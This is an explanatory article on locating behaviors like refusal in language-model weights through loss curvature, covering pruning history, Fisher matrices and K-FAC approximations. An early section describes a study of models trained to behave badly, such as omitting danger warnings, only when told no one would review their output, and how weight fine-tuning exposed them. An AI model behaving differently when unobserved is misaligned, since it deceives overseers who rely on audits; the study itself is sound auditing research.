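# Locating Behaviors in Neural Network Weights Through Loss Curvature

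## What it means to locate a behavior in a model's weights

Loss curvature measures how fast a neural network's error rises as its weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Engineers began using it in the late 1980s to decide which weights to remove from a network. Researchers now also use it to find the weights in a language model that a particular behavior depends on, such as refusing harmful requests or reciting passages of training text. A behavior here means a recognizable pattern in a model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Locating a behavior means identifying a part of the weights that the pattern depends on but the model's other behaviors mostly do not.

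### Weights, activations and layers

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses in this computation. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate results, which differ with every input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats weights and activations as complementary views of one computation, in which activations represent information and weights transform it.

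Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector h by a weight matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. With constant terms b₁ and b₂, the formula is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

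A behavior can span several heads, matrices or layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may implement this fact, but they argue that it corresponds to a single vector in the space of all weights. Such a vector is a weight direction, meaning a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights. Moving the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, while removing the direction entirely should not affect the output on other inputs. Braun and colleagues recovered known directions of this kind only in toy networks, so this account is a hypothesis for large models.

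### Why safety researchers look in the weights

Developers usually audit a model by prompting it and examining the answers, which works only for situations they think to try. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the output. One of them left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Kane and colleagues then trained a random 5% of each model's weights on blatant examples of the bad behavior. After this training, every model with the hidden behavior showed it more strongly than its control did.

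The weights therefore held evidence that prompting had not revealed. The experiment does not show where in the weights the evidence lay, because Kane and colleagues trained a random selection of them. The method also required the auditor to guess the behavior, though not the trigger, and the researchers did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

A second motive for locating behaviors in weights is to control them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations based on a model's activations are hard to relate to its weights, which makes it difficult to plan a precise edit or to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the data studied. They instead split the weight matrices into simple pieces, which they used to edit a small model of 67 million weights by hand.

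Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task, gives a more immediate reason. It changes the weights and can erode a model's refusals even when the new task is harmless. If developers knew which weights the refusals depended on, they could leave those unchanged. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried this by freezing the weights that ranked highest on a gradient-based score, and the models kept most of their safety through later fine-tuning.

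### Curvature in two weights

A loss is a number that is low when a model's outputs match some target. For language models, the usual loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the token that came next. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and training uses it to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Near a minimum, the slopes are close to zero for every weight, so we can no longer use them to tell which weights matter, but we can still use the second derivatives.

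Take a model with only two weights, a and b, and the loss

L = ½(100a² + b²).

The loss is lowest at a = b = 0, where its gradient (100a, b) is zero. Moving a by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.5, while moving b by the same amount raises it to only 0.005. b would have to move by 1 to raise the loss to 0.5. The second derivative, or curvature, is 100 along a and 1 along b, so the loss forms a valley with steep walls along a and a nearly flat floor along b.

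With many weights, the Hessian matrix H collects all the second derivatives, including those that mix two weights. For a small change δ in the weights and a gradient g, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

and the curvature along a direction v of length one is vᵀHv. Some directions have a special role. An eigenvector of H is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the factor of stretching, its eigenvalue, equals the curvature along it. The eigenvectors of a Hessian stand at right angles to one another, so they provide a set of axes that runs from the steepest direction to the flattest. In the example they coincide with a and b.

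In real networks they rarely line up with single weights. Rotating the same valley by 45 degrees gives

L = ½(50.5a² + 99ab + 50.5b²).

Each weight on its own now has curvature 50.5, so inspecting the weights one at a time would rank them as equals. But the curvature is 100 when both are raised together by the same amount, and 1 when one is raised and the other lowered by the same amount. The steep and flat parts of the valley still exist, but only as combinations of weights, so the search is for directions rather than individual weights.

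If a loss measures a behavior and has high curvature along some direction in weight space, then moving the weights slightly in that direction damages the behavior, so the behavior depends on how the weights are set along it. Where curvature is near zero, small moves leave the behavior intact. Curvature predicts only the effect of small moves, and deleting part of a network is often a large move, so curvature may not predict its effect.

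### Origins in pruning

Researchers first used this reasoning to shrink neural networks. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla deleted weights from a network that recognized handwritten zip-code digits. The network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had some 6.5 million entries, too many to handle at the time. They kept only the diagonal, which contains the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. They also assumed that training had reached a minimum and that terms beyond the second order were negligible. The predicted increase in loss from setting a weight u with curvature h to zero is then ½hu², which they called the weight's saliency.

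The formula is a better guide to which weights to delete than their size. Suppose the first valley above had its minimum at a = 0.5 and b = 2. Sorting by size would delete a, which would raise the loss by 12.5, while deleting b would raise it by only 2. In the digit network, deletion by saliency raised the error much less than deletion by size, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted error matched the real one until about 30% of the weights were gone, after which the terms the formula neglects became significant.

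Hassibi and Stork challenged the diagonal assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993). Every Hessian they examined had large off-diagonal entries, as the rotated valley does. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole inverse Hessian. It deletes the weight w with the smallest value of w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where [H⁻¹] is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. If the rotated valley has its minimum at a = b = 1, deleting a alone raises the loss by 25.25, but deleting a and increasing b by 0.98 raises it by only 0.99.

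Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon and sorting by size each picked a different weight to delete from a nine-weight network that computed exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, and retraining did not fix the other two. *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), extended the method to other error measures and tried a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the dominant eigenvectors of the Hessian.

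The full Hessian of a language model with 7 billion weights has roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute or store, so current work relies on approximations such as the Fisher matrix and K-FAC. The Fisher matrix is computed from gradients of the model's log-probabilities. K-FAC approximates each layer's block of the Fisher matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices.

### The loss decides what can be found

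Curvature always depends on a particular loss and a particular set of data, and that loss can rise even when the behavior of interest improves. In an early example, Le Cun and colleagues used saliencies to guide the removal of an entire layer from a larger digit-recognition network. The squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

The most common choice for language models is the training loss, averaged over a broad sample of text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) averaged it over about 20 million tokens. Averaging favors directions that many inputs share. A direction with curvature 100 on one example in ten thousand, and zero on the rest, adds only 0.01 to the average, while a direction with curvature 1 on every example adds 1. *Understanding Memorization via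 Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind that research, points out that this reverses the usual association of memorization with sharp curvature. The loss on a single memorized passage is sharply curved, but the directions that hold such passages look flat when the loss is averaged over a dataset.

A researcher interested in refusal can instead compute the loss on examples of refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimated curvature separately on 100 safety inputs and 100 science questions to compare what each set depended on. This approach makes a rare behavior easier to detect, but the result depends on the examples chosen. The loss may also measure the wrong thing, because the log-probability of a written refusal reflects its exact wording, and a model can refuse in many other words. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by having a second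 model judge how safe the first model's own answers were. They found that the weights their score picked out affected safety more than those picked out by scores based on the ordinary loss. Their score also scaled each weight differently, however, so the choice of loss may not account for the whole gain.

A further option dispenses with target texts and measures how far a changed model departs from the original. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the behavioral loss. For a model f with original weights θ* and altered weights θ, it is the average over n inputs x of the squared difference in outputs:

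L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

For language models, they suggest replacing the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They use a behavioral loss instead of the training loss because two settings of the weights can reach the same training loss while computing different functions, for example by making equally many mistakes on different questions. The behavioral loss would change between those settings even if the training loss stayed flat. The behavioral loss is also lowest at the original weights by construction, so the gradient term in the expansion above is exactly zero, even for a model whose training stopped early. This loss covers everything the model does on the chosen inputs, so it measures a single behavior only if the inputs are limited to that behavior. It also counts a harmless rewording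 as a change.

### Four tests of a location

A curvature estimate predicts what would happen if the weights changed, and the prediction can be wrong. Results from other methods of locating behaviors give reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) traced where language models appeared to store facts, then edited the facts at various layers. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked beyond what the choice of layer explained. Four tests, each of which changes the model, give a firmer basis for judging a claimed location.

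The first is necessity, which means that removing the direction should remove the behavior. Barez and colleagues score this as one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before, so a complete loss of the behavior scores 1. A low score may mean that the direction is irrelevant or that the network has a second route to the same output, as networks often do.

Removal should also leave other behaviors intact, a requirement called selectivity. If removal left a model unable to produce sentences, the model would also stop refusing harmful requests, and so would pass the necessity test. Barez and colleagues measure selectivity by dividing the effect on the target behavior by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. For refusal, a reasonable set would include general knowledge, fluency and the ability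 to follow harmless instructions.

Generalization requires the effect to hold on examples that were not used to find the direction. Otherwise the method may have found only the weights behind a hundred particular prompts. Qi and colleagues computed their scores on one collection of harmful requests and measured the damage on two others, which is a stronger test than holding out part of the same collection.

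The last test is whether the method beats a simple baseline. Damaging enough of any network will suppress almost any behavior, so the comparison has to include an equal number of random weights or directions, and preferably a simple rule such as sorting by size or gradient. Le Cun and colleagues compared their saliencies with both random choice and weight size. Barez and colleagues report that many newer interpretability methods lack adequate comparisons of this kind.

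## From the Hessian to the Fisher matrix

The most common substitutes for the full Hessian are the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix, which are identical for the usual language-model loss. The empirical Fisher differs from the Fisher matrix only in where its labels come from, but it can rank weight directions very differently.

### Splitting the Hessian

A network converts its weights θ and an input x into a vector of outputs z, and a loss ℓ then scores z against a target y. In a language model, z contains the logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The loss can curve for two reasons: ℓ may curve as the outputs change, and the outputs may curve as the weights change. With one weight and one output, applying the chain rule twice separates these effects:

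d²ℓ/dθ² = ℓ″(z) · (dz/dθ)² + ℓ′(z) · d²z/dθ².

With many weights and outputs, the same step gives

H = G + R, where G = mean of JᵀCJ and R = mean of Σₖ sₖ∇²zₖ.

The means are over the examples. J is the Jacobian, which lists the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. C is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, sₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to output k, and ∇²zₖ is the Hessian of that output with respect to the weights. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and R is the residual term. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, describes how G can also be obtained by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights and then taking the Hessian of the loss. A linear function has no curvature, so R disappears.

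The curvature of G along a weight direction v is the mean of (Jv)ᵀC(Jv), where Jv is the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v. This is never negative for squared error or cross-entropy (the negative log-probability loss of language models), because both are convex in the outputs. R can be negative along v, because the slopes sₖ and the curvatures of the outputs can each have either sign. If R is negative and larger in magnitude than G along v, the loss bends downward in that direction.

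A network with one weight in each of two layers, a and b, outputs ab for the input 1. Its loss is ½(ab − y)², where y is the target. At a = b = 1, G gives a curvature of 2 for raising both weights equally and 0 for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount, whatever the value of y. If y = 1, the network fits the target exactly, so R is zero and these are the true curvatures. If y = 4, the output is too low by 3 and the true curvatures are −1 and 3, respectively, so G ranks the two directions in the wrong order.

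Here R comes entirely from the interaction between layers, since ab is linear in each weight separately. In simple networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, R also vanishes within each layer but not between layers, as Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter*. So for these networks H and G are equal only in the blocks within layers, although Martens had written that the full matrices are equal. Transformers also multiply activations together and normalize them, and Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) note in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that such operations can add curvature even when every activation function is a ReLU.

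### When the residual term is small

R is zero if every slope sₖ is zero on every example, meaning the outputs are optimal for each one. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a bound on the gap between H and G that shrinks with these slopes. R can still be nonzero at a minimum of the loss, because slopes on different examples can cancel in the overall gradient while each remains large.

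A language model cannot meet this condition exactly, since text is never fully predictable. But for cross-entropy, the slope for token k is pₖ − 1 when k came next and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the model's probability for k. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, these slopes and R both average to zero over many continuations of the same context. A small set of refusals written by people or by another model may not follow the model's own probabilities, so R may be larger for that set.

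R is also small when the outputs are almost linear in the weights. Hong and colleagues cite theory that predicts this for very wide networks trained with a small learning rate, under assumptions about their initial weights.

Researchers can also choose a loss for which R is exactly zero, such as the behavioral loss, whose slopes are all zero at the original weights. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a loss of this kind to find flat directions, along which a network's weights can move with little effect on its outputs.

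For ordinary training losses, the evidence on R is mixed. *DOME* (2025) cites several studies that tie the largest Hessian eigenvalues to G. However, *PLATE* (2026) found R far larger than G along most of the directions it tested in a digit-recognition model. Both findings can be true if G accounts for the few steepest directions and R dominates in typical ones.

Optimization researchers generally prefer G anyway. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) explains that negative curvature would lead them to predict that the loss falls without limit, making training steps untrustworthy. Martens adds that every example contributes non-negative curvature to G, so the contributions cannot cancel, and a sample of the data gives a steadier estimate of G than of H. Hong and colleagues object that these reasons concern training, and that R may contain information that other applications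 need.

### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of log-probability gradients, with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Write p for the vector of predicted probabilities and e for a vector with a 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights is Jᵀ(e − p), so

F = mean of Jᵀ E[(e − p)(e − p)ᵀ] J,

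where E denotes the average over sampled labels. This inner average is the covariance matrix of e, which equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice with respect to the logits gives the same matrix. Therefore C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and F = G. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) points out that the equality depends on C not containing the label y.

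Suppose only two tokens are possible, with predicted probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each diagonal entry of C is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Sampling a label gives the likely token 90% of the time, with a squared slope of 0.01, and the unlikely token 10% of the time, with a squared slope of 0.81. The average squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which matches the diagonal entries of C.

The Fisher matrix F also measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight changes, independent of any target. For a small weight change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed predictions is approximately ½δᵀFδ. F is therefore the exact Hessian, at the original weights, of the behavioral loss based on that divergence. High curvature in F along a direction means that the predictions change quickly along it, whether or not they are correct.

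When the search uses refusal data, the text therefore matters mainly because it supplies the contexts for the model's predictions. The token that actually follows a context does not affect the calculation at that position.

### Why the empirical Fisher differs

The empirical Fisher is the same average of gradient products, computed with the labels in the data. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, because those labels do not come from the model's predictions. In the two-token example, it gives 0.01 if the data contain the likely token, which is nine times too small, and 0.81 if they contain the unlikely one, which is nine times too large.

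For squared-error regression, Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix by the square of its error. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Half the inputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), so each weight affects half the examples. The model misses its targets by 0.1 on inputs that use w₁ and by 2 on inputs that use w₂. For each type of input, it misses above and below equally often, so training has reached a minimum.

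The model is linear, so R is zero, and the true curvature is ½ × 1² = 0.5 for both weights. The empirical Fisher gives ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 for w₁ and ½ × 2² = 2 for w₂. If both weights equal 1, deleting either one raises the loss by 0.25. With h taken from the empirical Fisher, the saliency formula from Optimal Brain Damage, ½hu², would predict increases of 0.0025 and 1. Anyone who relied on these estimates would rank w₂ as 400 times more important than w₁ and might discard w₁ as unused, although the predictions on half of the inputs depend entirely on w₁.

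In a search for a behavior, this error favors text the model predicts badly. If a model refuses reliably, it assigns high probability to its usual refusals, so their gradients are small and the loss looks flat in the weights that produce them. Oddly worded refusals, to which the model assigns low probability, produce large gradients and dominate the matrix. The search may then find weights that affect unusual wording instead of the weights that refusals depend on.

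The true Fisher matrix reduces this problem but does not remove it, because cross-entropy becomes flat when a model is confident. If the model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.999 and that token appears in the data, the true Fisher is about 0.001, while the empirical Fisher is 0.000001.

The main argument for the empirical Fisher is that it approaches the true one when a model fits its data well. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this holds only if the model can match the true distribution and has enough data for its size. Their logistic regression examples show that high accuracy does not imply that the matrices agree. They agreed for a model that met both conditions but classified only 73% of cases correctly, and disagreed for models that violated the conditions but classified at least 85% correctly.

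When a model is large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, its gradients on individual examples approach zero. The empirical Fisher then approaches zero too, but the Hessian generally does not. The empirical Fisher still helps some training methods. Kunstner and colleagues suggest this may be because it measures noise in the gradients.

Convenience does not justify using the empirical Fisher matrix either, since sampling one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation. Many papers call the empirical Fisher just "the Fisher", and some studies of refusal use it, so readers need to check whether the labels came from the data or the model before they trust a ranking.

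### Keeping only the diagonal

The true Fisher matrix has as many entries as the Hessian. The simplest way to shrink it is to keep only the diagonal, which contains the mean squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to each weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the diagonal has only 7 billion entries.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses these numbers to keep a network from forgetting old tasks. While the network learns a new task, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

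(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task and leaves the others free to change.

Some unlearning methods, which try to remove the effects of chosen training data, apply the idea in reverse. They compute one diagonal on data the model should forget and another on data it should retain, then shrink the weights whose entries are much larger in the first.

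These methods treat the weights as independent, an assumption Hassibi and Stork challenged in pruning. In the rotated valley, where both diagonal entries are 50.5, a penalty based on the diagonal would be about 50 times too strong for harmless moves along the flat floor and only half as strong as it should be for harmful moves up the steep walls.

The error grows when a behavior is spread over many weights. Suppose a behavior depends on a direction that has a curvature of 100 and changes 10,000 weights by equal amounts. Each of those weights has a diagonal entry of 100/10,000 = 0.01. An unrelated weight with a curvature of 1 would have an entry a hundred times larger, so it would rank above all of them.

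The diagonal also cannot separate behaviors that use the same weights in different combinations. If one behavior depends on the sum of two weights and another on their difference, both behaviors can produce the same diagonal. Shrinking the weights to remove one behavior would damage the other, so a location based on the diagonal may fail the selectivity test.

### Exact curvature without storing the matrix

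Researchers can work with the exact Hessian if they only need its product with a chosen vector v. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. They compute it by taking the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiating the result with respect to the weights. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* attributes this method to Pearlmutter (1994) and implements it with two backward passes, the calculations used to obtain gradients during training.

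The product Hv has only one entry per weight, and computing it takes an amount of computation proportional to that of evaluating the network. If v has length one, its dot product with Hv is vᵀHv, the exact curvature along v. Checking the curvature along a candidate direction for a behavior therefore takes as much computation as a few gradient calculations on the same data.

Products with G take similarly little computation. Each requires one forward pass to find Jv, a multiplication by C, and one backward pass to multiply by Jᵀ. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) puts the total at about twice the computation of an ordinary backward pass.

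Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H can find the steepest directions without a candidate direction, because each multiplication magnifies the vector's steepest component the most. In the rotated valley, the vector v = (1, 0) changes only the first weight. Multiplying it by H gives (50.5, 49.5), and multiplying again gives (5000.5, 4999.5), which is almost exactly the steep direction that raises both weights equally.

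The Lanczos method makes better use of the same products. At each step, it multiplies the latest vector by H, subtracts the parts that point along earlier vectors, and rescales the remainder to length one. After m steps, this yields m perpendicular vectors and a small m × m matrix that describes how H acts on them. The largest eigenvalues of this matrix usually approximate those of H well after far fewer steps than there are weights. With random starting vectors, the method can also estimate the overall distribution of eigenvalues without finding the individual eigenvectors.

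Lanczos still takes a lot of compute and memory for a language model. Every step needs a Hessian-vector product over the same full set of examples, because a different batch has a different Hessian. To recover directions as well as eigenvalues, researchers must also store the vectors or compute them again. For a model with 7 billion weights, one vector takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 100 vectors take 2.8 terabytes. Researchers can feasibly find a few dozen of the most sharply curved directions, but not the vast number of moderately curved or nearly flat ones, where a behavior that appears on few inputs may well lie.

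Some methods, including Optimal Brain Surgeon, need the inverse of the Hessian, and products with the inverse take much more computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) replaces H with G + λI, which adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue so that the inverse exists. The standard iterative method approximates the answer through repeated products with this matrix. It can take thousands of steps because the largest curvature limits the step size. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and a very small λ, the error along the flatter direction shrinks by only about 1% per step.

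### Curvature depends on how the weights are scaled

Comparing layers by their curvature can mislead researchers even when the curvature is exact. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this fact to show that multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged. But this rescaling changes the Hessian from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. They prove that, for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some choice of α makes the largest eigenvalue as large as they like.

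In the network with output ab and a target of 1, for example, each weight has a curvature of 1 when a = b = 1. Setting a = 10 and b = 0.1 gives the same output but changes the curvature to 0.01 for a and 100 for b. A ranking by curvature would then put the second layer above the first by a factor of 10,000, although deleting either weight still reduces the output to zero.

Transformers allow the same rescaling whatever their activation function. In an attention head, one matrix computes the values that the head moves between tokens, and another writes the result to the residual stream. Multiplying the first matrix by α and dividing the second by α does not change the output. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix does not help, because the Fisher matrix changes with the scale of the weights in the same way.

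Raw curvature is therefore a poor basis for claims such as "refusal depends mostly on the later layers". The problem can also arise within a single matrix, because each neuron in a ReLU network can be rescaled separately in this way. Multiplying each weight's curvature by the square of the weight gives a measure that doesn't depend on these rescalings. In the example, ½hu² is 0.5 for both weights before and after rescaling, and deleting either weight raises the loss by exactly that amount. For directions that combine many weights, researchers can change each component by the same proportion of its size, or remove it, and compare how much the model's predictions change.

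## How Kronecker factoring makes curvature affordable

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates the curvature for a weight matrix using two small matrices, one describing the activations that enter the weight matrix and the other describing the gradients at its output. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method as a way to train networks in fewer steps. K-FAC is useful for locating behaviors mainly because it gives an approximate curvature for as many directions as there are weights, while repeated Hessian-vector products can recover a few dozen of the directions of highest curvature in a language model.

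### K-FAC for one weight matrix

A weight matrix W multiplies an input vector a, and the result Wa passes to the rest of the network. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to Wa. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the matrix gaᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. So at a single token, the vectors g and a determine a gradient with millions of entries.

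K-FAC works with weight directions of the form uvᵀ, where u and v have length one. Moving W along uvᵀ adds u to the layer's output in proportion to how far the input points along v. The Fisher curvature along this direction is

E[(u·g)²(v·a)²],

where E is the average over tokens and sampled labels. To approximate it for many directions at once, K-FAC takes four steps:

1. Run a sample of text through the model and record a at every token.
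2. At every token, sample a next token from the model's own predictions, and backpropagate its log-probability to obtain g.
3. Average the outer products to form A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. (G here is the gradient matrix, not the Gauss-Newton matrix.)
4. Compute the eigenvectors v and eigenvalues μ of A, and the eigenvectors u and eigenvalues λ of G.

In the second step, the sampled tokens serve only as labels, and the model's input is still the real text. Recent work such as *Under the Influence* (2026) also samples its labels from the model.

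The exact Fisher block for W is E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ]. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. K-FAC averages the two parts separately and multiplies afterwards:

F ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A.

Some papers write A ⊗ G instead. The order depends on whether the weight matrix is flattened into a vector row by row or column by column. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* reports that the literature tends to flatten by column and software by row.

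Each eigenvector of G ⊗ A is a product uvᵀ of an eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A, and its eigenvalue is the product λμ of their eigenvalues. λ measures how strongly the predictions change when the layer's output moves along u, and μ is the mean squared size of the inputs along v. K-FAC assigns a direction high curvature if both λ and μ are large.

### The saving

A 4096 by 11008 weight matrix, typical of language models with 7 billion weights, has about 45 million weights. Its full Fisher block therefore has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, which take up 8 petabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC instead stores the two factors A and G, which have 11008² and 4096² entries. Together that is about 1.4 × 10⁸ entries, or just over half a gigabyte. K-FAC builds all 45 million directions from the factors' 15,104 eigenvectors.

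Computation falls even more sharply, because the number of operations needed to find eigenvectors grows with the cube of a matrix's width. The full block takes on the order of 10²³ operations, compared with 10¹² for the two factors. Inversion also becomes easier, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. To multiply a weight direction V by the inverse of the approximate block, researchers only need to compute G⁻¹VA⁻¹.

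For this matrix, updating the averages A and G takes about three times as many multiplications as applying W to the same tokens. But Martens and Grosse point out that the storage does not grow with the amount of data, so the averages can cover millions of tokens.

Many studies still apply K-FAC to only part of a model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) fit it only to MLP matrices. *Under the Influence* includes every linear layer except the last. That layer produces the logits, so its gradient matrix would need a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A search restricted to MLPs cannot place a behavior in the attention heads, even if the behavior depends on them.

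### Ignoring curvature between matrices

K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and sets the curvature that links different matrices to zero. This doesn't affect directions within one matrix, but it can distort any direction that spans several.

In the earlier two-layer network with output ab, the Gauss-Newton curvature was 2 for raising both weights equally and 0 for raising one while lowering the other. Without the link between the layers, both directions appear to have a curvature of 1. If several layers store a fact together, as in Braun and colleagues' blue-sky example, K-FAC can at best find the separate pieces, with no information about which ones belong together.

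Martens and Grosse justified this step with an argument about the inverse of the Fisher matrix. An entry of the inverse is small if one weight's gradient helps little in predicting another's when all the other gradients are known. They expected weights in the same layer to help most with such predictions, and weights in distant layers to help little. In their test network, the inverse separated approximately by layer, but the Fisher matrix itself did not. The argument therefore supports training methods and influence functions, which use the inverse, more than it supports a search for steep directions across layers, which uses the matrix itself.

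Hong and colleagues describe another, theoretical argument. As the number of possible outputs of a network grows, the links between blocks shrink relative to the blocks themselves. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. But the proofs cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, and only at random initial weights.

### Separating activations from gradients

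Within one matrix, K-FAC replaces the exact curvature E[(u·g)²(v·a)²] with the product of two averages:

E[(u·g)²] · E[(v·a)²] = λμ.

The two are equal if the squares are uncorrelated, meaning that inputs with a large component along v are no more likely than others to have a large gradient along u. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) emphasizes that this assumption is about products of activations and products of gradients. Individual activations need not be independent of individual gradients, and they aren't, because activations affect the gradients.

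Sampling labels from the model helps here too. The average gradient over the model's own predictions is zero for every input, so activations and gradients are uncorrelated, even though they are not independent. Martens and Grosse used this to derive a formula for the approximation error. The error is zero if activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, though Martens and Grosse knew of no reason to expect that. With labels from the data, the average gradient for a given input is generally not zero, and the derivation fails.

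K-FAC is exact for a network made only of linear layers and trained with squared error (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023, *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*). In such a network, the gradients have the same second moments for every input, so separating them from the activations introduces no error. More generally, Martens and Grosse call the separation a "major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions.

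The approximation fails when particular inputs produce particular gradients. Suppose a layer handles two kinds of example, and write e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). With probability 0.7, an example has a = g = e₁. With probability 0.3, it has a = g = e₂. (The sign of g may vary with the sampled label, but the curvature depends only on squares.) A and G are then both diagonal, with entries 0.7 and 0.3, and K-FAC multiplies these entries:

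| Weight direction | True curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| e₁e₁ᵀ | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| e₁e₂ᵀ | 0 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| e₂e₁ᵀ | 0 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| e₂e₂ᵀ | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The two middle directions have no effect on any prediction, because no example combines the input e₁ with the gradient e₂ or the reverse. K-FAC still ranks both above e₂e₂ᵀ, which matters for 30% of the examples, so keeping only the top three directions would discard e₂e₂ᵀ and retain the two that have no effect.

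The error grows as the second kind of example becomes rarer. If its probability is p, the true curvature along e₂e₂ᵀ is p, but K-FAC estimates it as p². For a behavior that appears in 1% of examples, K-FAC would underestimate the curvature by a factor of 100 and give each of the two empty directions 99 times as much curvature as e₂e₂ᵀ.

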